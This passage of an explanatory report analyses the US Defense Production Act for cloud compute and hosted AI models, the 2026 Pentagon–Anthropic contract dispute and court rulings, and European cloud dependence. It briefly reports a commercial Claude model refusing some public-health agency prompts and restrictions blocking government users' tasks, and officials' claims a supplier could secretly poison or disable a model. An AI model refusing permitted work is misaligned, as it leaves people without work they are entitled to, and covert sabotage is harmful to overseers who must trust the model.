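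A supplier that needs parts or services to fill a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for a hosted model, the developer could use the rating to get chips from a cloud company. The cloud company's other customers who lost capacity as a result might have no connection with the developer.

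### Refusal, lawsuits and penalties

Being sold out is not a valid reason to refuse a rated order. The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. If it can't meet the delivery date even after postponing lower-priority work, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may refuse the order altogether in a few cases, including these:

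- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't sell that item or perform that service.
- The supplier produces the item or service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The exception for a company's own use could protect a lot of computing power, because companies such as Meta and Google run many of their chips for their own products. If such a company has also rented some out, it only has to accept rated orders up to the greater of the quantity or share it supplied to others in those two years. Officials therefore couldn't assume that every chip in the country was available to them, although BIS can override these grounds for refusal.

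Customers who lose their place in the queue generally can't sue the supplier, and the Act doesn't compensate them. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering its jets late during the Vietnam War, and a federal appeals court held in 1976 that the manufacturer could rely on the Act even where officials had asked for priority informally.

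A person who wilfully breaks the priority rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a cloud company, but the prison term might worry its managers. Baker adds that federal courts can order a company to comply.

### An example with 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider has 100,000 identical chips and has committed 90,000 of them. The Navy has 10,000 under an earlier DO order. An AI developer has 45,000 on a one-year contract, and banks, hospitals and other businesses have 20,000 on similar contracts. The other 15,000 committed chips go to customers who pay a low price and accept that the provider may interrupt their work. The Air Force then sends a DO order for 30,000 chips for 90 days.

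The provider first uses its 10,000 idle chips. It can't take any from the Navy, whose order has the same rating and came first, so it must take the other 20,000 from the 80,000 chips that unrated customers are using, which cuts those customers' combined capacity by a quarter.

The regulations don't rank unrated customers, so the provider decides how to divide the loss among them. It could cut them all by 25%, but it would more likely start with the 15,000 interruptible chips, because those customers have agreed to the risk. It would then take the other 5,000 from the developer, which would lose 11% of its chips and have to slow down a training run. Over 90 days, unrated customers would lose 43 million chip-hours, about 15 times what DeepSeek needed for the full training of V3.

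On day 31 the provider receives a DX order for immediate use of 70,000 chips for 30 days and accepts it at once. The table shows how many chips each customer has.

| Customer | Before the orders | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Idle | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Interruptible customers | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Banks, hospitals and other businesses | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| AI developer | 45,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
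| Navy (DO) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Air Force (DO) | – | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| New order (DX) | – | – | 70,000 |

The DX order takes all 60,000 chips that unrated customers still had. The other 10,000 it needs come from the Air Force, whose DO order has the later delivery date, because the regulations give priority to the DO order due first. On day 61, each customer's allocation returns to the number in the middle column.

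The result depends heavily on the size of the second order, and also on its rating. If it were for 40,000 chips, the provider could still fill both DO orders completely, and unrated customers would keep 20,000 chips. If the 70,000-chip order had a DO rating, the provider would have to reject the requested date, because filling the order would interfere with the two earlier ones. It would offer day 91 instead.

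A hospital in this example has no better claim than a video-game studio unless a government agency also rates the hospital's order. The provider has to displace customers only if it can't otherwise meet the order's delivery date, so it can protect them somewhat by renting chips from a competitor. But if the competitor is also full, the rating passes to it and its customers are displaced instead.

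### The power to demand information

Officials need to know who has 30,000 chips before they can sensibly order them. Section 705 of the Act lets the government survey companies, inspect their records and issue subpoenas to assess the country's industrial capacity. Baker thinks it could help officials decide how to increase computing power and identify American companies able to make parts that now come from abroad. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that in peacetime it would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

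President Biden's October 2023 order used the Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to disclose the location and computing power of clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The invented provider above would have been close to that threshold if all its chips were in one data centre.

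Critics objected that Congress meant section 705 for finding shortages in the industrial base, not for supervising a technology continuously. Supporters could reply that the government can't plan for the defence uses or risks of a model it knows nothing about. No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order. BIS had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. The revocation ended those demands but left the underlying power intact, and another president could use it again while the Act remains in force.

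### In force until 11 December

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date from 30 September. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on 2 September. Congress is now discussing another stopgap that would last until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). That bill would also have to extend the Act to keep the expiring provisions in force.

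A short lapse wouldn't free suppliers from orders they had already accepted. The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025. During that lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already had a rating. The protection from customers' lawsuits never expires. In the invented case, the Air Force would keep its chips during a lapse, but a new customer without such a contract could not get priority over other customers.

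Congress is also considering longer-term bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the president to use Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of August.

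In June the bill's main sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) attaches the emergency condition only to control of general distribution in the civilian market. On that wording, an ordinary rated order for chips might not need an emergency at all. Davidson's amendment would also:

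- limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days;
- raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000; and
- let officials waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies under the priority system.

The last change could matter more for AI than the emergency condition, because regulations set out the grounds on which a supplier can refuse an order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Gary Palmer of Alabama, would instead only extend the current Act to September 2031. None of these proposals is law.

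### Does the Act cover cloud capacity?

There is a good case that priority orders can cover rented computing power, because Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, and cloud companies already sell chip time by the hour to anyone who can pay. Baker suggests that the government could give its own needs priority in cloud computing, in a crisis or more generally. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, points out that Congress expanded the Act's definition of national defence in 2003 to cover protecting critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. The government recognises information technology as a critical infrastructure sector.

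A cloud company could still dispute particular orders. It might show that it used the chips only for itself, or that it had never offered the service described in the order. The government might want 30,000 chips in one guarded building with staff cleared for secret work. If the provider had those chips spread across five ordinary commercial data centres, priority over other customers would not make those sites secure.

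Baker notes that disputes under the Act rarely reach the courts and that most leading cases date from the 1950s. A judge would therefore have little modern precedent on cloud services. But an order for a standard service at the standard price is close to what the Act has always covered.

### Does it cover hosted access?

Companies also sell access to finished models, but an order for access is harder to define than an order for trucks, which a ministry can count when they arrive. An order for hosted access needs to specify the model, the amount of text it will process and how quickly it must respond. Otherwise, neither side could tell whether the developer had filled the order. Some developers already sell guaranteed throughput to large customers, so a rated order could use the same units.

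The government would have a weaker claim to an unreleased model, because the developer could say that it doesn't supply the model or that only its own staff use it. This gap matters because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. A small early-access programme might strengthen the government's claim. For instance, once Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners, it would have had trouble claiming that it didn't supply the model.

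A rated order for hosted access also doesn't give the government the model's weights. The government could order a copy of them, but a developer that never sells or licenses its weights would have good grounds to refuse.

### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to win a contract dispute with Anthropic, rather than to have its orders filled first. The Pentagon was already using Claude, but the disputed terms restricted some military uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and officials warned that they might otherwise invoke the Act to force it to comply. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported on the threat the day before the deadline. The deadline passed without such an order, and the Pentagon blacklisted the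 company instead.

Officials never published a draft order, so it is unclear exactly what they would have demanded. Rozenshtein, who later analysed the Fable 5 shutdown, argued that week that a Pentagon demand for a newly trained model would be much harder to justify than a demand for the existing model on different terms.

The government's best argument on terms of use is that it would be ordering a product Anthropic already supplied. The Act lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract, and that power would mean little if the company could accept the order but forbid the use the government needed it for. A steel company can't sell armour plate to the army on condition that the army never sends the tanks abroad. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions were an attempt to control a service after selling it.

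Anthropic could answer that the regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and that restrictions it imposes on every customer look like regular terms. The government might reply that this phrase covers prices, deposits and delivery charges, not limits on how a customer uses the product. Unlike a steel company, Anthropic also runs or maintains its product after the sale. The regulations don't clearly settle the question, and the answer could change if Anthropic had already waived some restrictions for other government customers.

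The government's case for demanding changes to the model itself looks weaker. If it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests, the company could argue that it doesn't make that product. Title I governs the order in which a supplier does existing work, and doesn't clearly require it to develop something new. It also expressly excludes employment contracts, so officials couldn't use a priority order to make an engineer stay to do the retraining.

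The government could reply that developers routinely adapt models for important customers, so making a special version is part of what they sell. That seems persuasive for a small adjustment of a kind the company has made before, such as turning off a filter that blocks discussion of explosives, but less so for months of new training against the company's wishes. Anthropic might also have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model says, though this would be largely untested under this Act.

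Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon contradicted itself by threatening both to exclude the company as a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security. A government can need a product and distrust its maker, so the two positions aren't strictly incompatible. But a judge might reasonably ask why officials wanted to compel a company to supply them when they were also prepared to exclude it.

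The threat could have put pressure on Anthropic even if a court would eventually have rejected the order. The Act protects a company that complies from its customers' lawsuits, but a company that refuses an order it believes is invalid risks prosecution if it is wrong. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reasons to recommend complying first and challenging the order afterwards. This would be awkward if the government demanded that a model be retrained, because it would have the altered model before a judge decided whether it was entitled to it.

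### Putting American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have given priority to American companies rather than to the state. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The Senate included the proposal in its defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final law in December 2025.

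Supporters, including Microsoft, argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait for scarce chips while a rival country received them. Nvidia denied that its sales to China deprived American customers of anything. If Nvidia was right, the requirement would have added paperwork without redirecting many chips. If Nvidia was wrong, the biggest American cloud companies would probably have gained most, because they can place the largest orders.

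BIS adopted a similar idea in its January 2026 rule for chips such as the H200, which requires exporters to show that sales to China won't leave American customers short. Unlike a rated order, this condition displaces only foreign buyers, so it doesn't help the Pentagon if American companies have already rented out every chip.

### European priority powers

The European Union has two laws with similar powers, but neither was written for cloud computing. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, the member states can declare a crisis stage when a serious shortage of semiconductors threatens important sectors. The European Commission can then order certain factories, mainly ones that received special status or public support, to make crisis-relevant chips first. A company can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or if the order would place an unreasonable economic burden on it. As in the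 United States, a company isn't liable to customers whose orders it delays in order to comply. If it ignores the order, it faces daily penalties based on its turnover.

This power could help a carmaker or hospital equipment company that needs ordinary chips, but it would do little for an AI developer in Paris. Europe doesn't manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and the Commission can't order a factory in Taiwan to favour European customers.

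The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers other goods in a declared emergency. The Commission can ask a company to prioritize an order, and the company can refuse if it explains why. The law excludes semiconductors, and its priority provision concerns goods, so it is poorly suited to rented chips or hosted models.

Both European powers can be used only after a political decision that a crisis exists, whereas an American contracting officer can place a DO-rated order under an approved programme at any time. Suppliers outside the United States don't have to accept the rating, but the Pentagon has arrangements with several allied governments under which their companies can agree to give its orders priority.

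### A public cloud

Dodge proposes using the Act to build a government-owned cloud for research and other public purposes. The president could buy AI chips under Title III, which covers purchases, loans and subsidies, and use Title I to get them before other customers. The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, to which Congress gave $588 million in fiscal year 2024.

If an H100 costs $30,000, that entire sum would buy about 19,600 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. OpenAI was using almost 90 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A public cloud of this size could be very useful to universities, but the government would still depend on private companies for large jobs.

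The law also normally requires the president to find that the purchase is essential to national defence and that the market won't otherwise meet the need. Projects above $50 million need congressional approval, although Dodge notes that presidents often waive these conditions. The House bill would replace that approval with a notice to Congress for projects above $100 million. It would also raise the Fund's carryover limit from $750 million to $2 billion.

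Dodge acknowledges that buying scarce chips this way could displace other important users, such as a company making lifesaving medical equipment, an example from a government report he cites. The objection is strongest if the public cloud would mostly serve researchers whose work could wait a few months. It is weaker if the government buys new chips gradually, without using Title I, but then it needs the Act mainly for funding.

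The current administration has shown more interest in using the Act for other industries. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported in October that the administration planned to fund fuel production, although experts doubted the benefits. The Defense Department's $30.4 billion request for the Act in fiscal year 2027 includes large sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

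### Buying capacity in advance

The government can avoid most of these legal arguments by signing a contract before it needs the chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, keeping 30,000 chips idle and available for a year would cost about $526 million. Using a rated order to get them for 90 days would cost about $130 million. The rated order looks almost $400 million cheaper because the government hasn't paid to keep the chips available. When the emergency comes, other customers bear part of that cost through delays and lost work.

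A better contract would let the provider rent the reserved chips to customers who agree to leave at short notice. If those customers required a 30% discount and the government paid for it, the annual cost would fall to about $158 million. Airlines have a similar arrangement in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, promising aircraft for military emergencies in return for access to government business in peacetime. A cloud contract could also specify which buildings are secure, how quickly the provider must clear the machines, and which model versions will be available.

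This wouldn't work for every emergency. Officials may underestimate how many chips they need, and a provider could break its promise if another customer offered enough money. A rated order is a useful backup in both cases. The Act helped in the pandemic, when the government used priority orders eighteen times in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to the makers of vaccines and treatments, according to Baker. But Schadlow (2025) finds in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the Act has a mixed record of making lasting improvements to the defence industry.

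For predictable needs, advance purchase seems better than compulsion, even at a higher price. The displaced customers have accepted the risk of displacement in exchange for a discount, and the provider can plan around the government's needs. If officials rely on rated orders instead, customers with urgent work have a reason to pay for spare capacity elsewhere, possibly outside the United States.

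## Contract terms and the exclusion of AI suppliers

A government that reserves computing power or access to a model in advance must also agree with the supplier on how it may use them. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to reach such an agreement. The Pentagon went beyond a dissatisfied customer's usual option of buying elsewhere and used two supply-chain security laws to keep Anthropic's products out of other companies' defence work. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions on whether it could lawfully do so.

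### How the Pentagon buys clouds and models

The Pentagon rents much of its cloud capacity through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract it signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The contract allows up to $9 billion of orders, and the four companies compete for individual orders, which can cover secret as well as unclassified work. If one company refuses a job, the Pentagon can give it to another, although moving a system already running on one cloud is much harder.

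In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office also made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military users often reach a model through another company, such as a contractor that builds it into intelligence software. They can also use commercial models on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026.

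### What a usage policy can stop

AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers must agree not to do. The supplier of a hosted model can enforce its policy by blocking requests, changing the model or closing the account. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

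Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for national security users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, whose details the government did not dispute. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and the cloud companies have tested it.

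On those systems the usage policy was therefore only a contractual promise. If an officer broke it, Anthropic probably wouldn't find out. The promise still mattered, because military planners can't sensibly design a system around breaking a contract, and a supplier that discovered a breach could sue or decline to provide the next model.

### From partnership to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

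The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The law leaves a lot of room for both surveillance and autonomous weapons. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. A model could combine these records into individual profiles of a hundred million people, far more than a human analyst could ever read. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Congress had not written existing law with this in mind. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, made the same point in a brief introduced by their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties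 Union* (2026). Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the secretary can change it. Amodei objected to such weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened to exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act if it refused. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

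At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his own directive a little over an hour later. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

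### What each measure forbade

The government took four overlapping measures against the company. The table shows how much they differed in scope.

| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to stop | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies | Using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out | Agencies could not lawfully carry it out |
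| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Including Anthropic's products in those systems | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Claude in the department's systems or on its contracts | Lawful |

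Hegseth's post was by far the broadest. Read literally, it would have forced Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

The surviving exclusion is narrower. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A firm that designs radar for the Navy and milking machines for dairies can still use Claude on the milking machines, but it has to keep the two kinds of work apart. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

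Many agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours or days. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government pointed to Anthropic's strong growth that spring, but by then a court had suspended most of the measures.

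### The San Francisco judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under the newer one go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case on the older statute, § 3252, which Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report warned of attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. She blocked the measures challenged in that case on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

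Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this describes covert attacks and that an open refusal to accept a contract term doesn't qualify. Otherwise, she reasoned, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

She also examined the government's justification, which consisted entirely of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and he repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. A week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates. By the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a model already running on military systems,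 and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" the next one.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. The statute also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any.

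On the constitutional claims, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. The government asked for the extra latitude that courts allow when an agency chooses its contractors. Lin replied that a boycott extending to private business was an exercise of sovereign power, and that the measures would fail even with that latitude. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier.

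### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The exclusion under § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, stayed in force throughout. The court in Washington declined to suspend it in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict.

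At the hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas, who worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Neomi Rao, who called it "a fundamental black box". Both concerns are good reasons to be careful with any large language model, but they don't distinguish Claude from its competitors.

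On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains how the majority applied these words. To manipulate something can simply mean to operate or control it skilfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow. On this reading, a supplier that builds limits into its model controls how the model works, and it denies a use when the model refuses a request. The supplier's motive is irrelevant,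 because the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

The majority also found factual support for the Pentagon's concern, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once prevented government users from completing tasks, and that there had been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. They held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. They also thought Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

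Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, read the same definition as a list of hostile acts. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator, even if it has been completely open about them.

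The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't all require malice. But a general phrase like "otherwise manipulate" usually takes its meaning from the specific words before it, and it would be strange to put an openly published licence condition in the same category as sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

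### Where the rulings conflict

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | Anthropic had a fair one |
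| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands, 2–1 |

The different wording of the statutes can explain the disagreement about intent but not the one about motive, since Hegseth made both determinations on the same day after the same quarrel.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and explicitly tied it to the contract term, which favours the majority in Washington. But Amodei had already published an essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject by then, and Michael's memorandum says the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth also complained in his post of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Most plausibly, Anthropic would have lost its military business for refusing the term in any case, but its public stance helps explain why the punishment was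 so broad and so highly publicised.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

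### Can an army depend on a supplier that sets limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces need to know in advance that their tools will work. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) the uncertainty created when a vendor essential to a mission "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the demand was unreasonable, because an officer defending a ship against a swarm of drones can't wait for a company executive to answer the phone.

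This is a strong reason not to put Claude in a weapon, and probably a good reason to prefer suppliers without such terms. It is a weaker reason to remove Claude from software that translates documents or checks maintenance records, where neither limit would ever matter. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by barring contractors on sensitive systems from relying on any model whose licence forbids lawful military uses. Such a rule would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors. It would also have reached subcontractors, which was a reason the government gave for needing the designation.

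Anthropic's best argument is that other suppliers could be treated the same way. Many technology companies restrict how customers use their products. For example, a mapping company might forbid the use of its data for targeting, and a maker of facial recognition software might forbid live surveillance of crowds. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat either company as a supply-chain risk once it decided that the restriction endangered national security. The secretary must still make written findings, and a court can review them, but the D.C. Circuit's deference suggests that the review will be light. A company that expects light review has good reason to keep its objections private or drop them.

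The government's conduct also makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. Within weeks of the designation, officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency had started to use it, according to press reports cited by Lin. An agency that suspected a supplier of poisoning its models would be unlikely to ask for the latest one. It is much more plausible that the government feared Anthropic would refuse a request at an inconvenient moment, but that counts as a supply-chain risk only under the majority's reading of the 2018 law.

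### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term but said the contract also cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

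OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve its own security-cleared staff. This gives it more ability to interfere with a running service than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not access the copies. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which had stricter contract wording, and signed with OpenAI, which kept more technical control. That choice makes sense if officials mainly cared about who has the legal right to decide, but it fits poorly with Michael's warning about a model failing in the middle of an operation.

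xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's wording a few days before the deadline. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April, in a contract that discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight but gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. In May the Pentagon announced further agreements for its classified networks with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Hegseth's claim that he had other vendors to choose from was evidently true, which also weakens the case that he needed an emergency power to replace this one.

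### Clauses for the whole government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and would not allow the system to refuse requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would also require AI systems to be American and bar suppliers from training their models on government data.

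A published clause is fairer than a designation in that every bidder can read it before deciding whether to compete. But the GSA's version would apply the military's demand to agencies that have no battlefield emergencies, such as one that wants a chatbot to answer questions about farm subsidies. Suppliers would also find it hard to comply. A model's refusals come partly from its training, and nobody can easily separate those that reflect company policy from those that reflect caution about a wrong or dangerous answer. Many companies that sell AI to the government build on somebody else's model, so they could not promise an irrevocable licence unless the developer had granted them one.

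## Foreign dependence and sovereign clouds

The Pentagon can bargain hard with AI suppliers because it is a large customer and most of the suppliers are American. A Danish hospital that rents computing power from the same companies has little influence over them and none over the American government, which can give those companies orders.

The US government can instruct the supplier, whose headquarters, managers and bank accounts are in the United States, so it needs no legal power over the hospital. The supplier can carry out the order in Denmark within minutes because it manages its data centres there remotely. Its Danish subsidiary may be a separate company under Danish law, but it usually depends on the parent for software, engineers and administrator passwords.

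### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain that companies looking for efficiency build global networks around a few hubs, most of which end up in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

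SWIFT is a messaging service near Brussels that banks use to send one another payment instructions. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank can't easily leave, because the banks it deals with would have to leave too. The United States and its European allies have used SWIFT to trace terrorist finance and to exclude Iranian banks.

A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they cut off other countries. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that export control has since become such an institution for AI models, even if the letter stretched the law.

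According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

But the Danish hospital, unlike a bank that relies on SWIFT, can leave Amazon even if nobody else does. It stays because big providers are cheap and moving old systems is slow and expensive. A government can therefore reduce its dependence one system at a time.

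### Access to data and denial of service

The US CLOUD Act of 2018, which Europeans often cite as the reason to avoid American clouds, concerns only access to data. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress then changed the law so that a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

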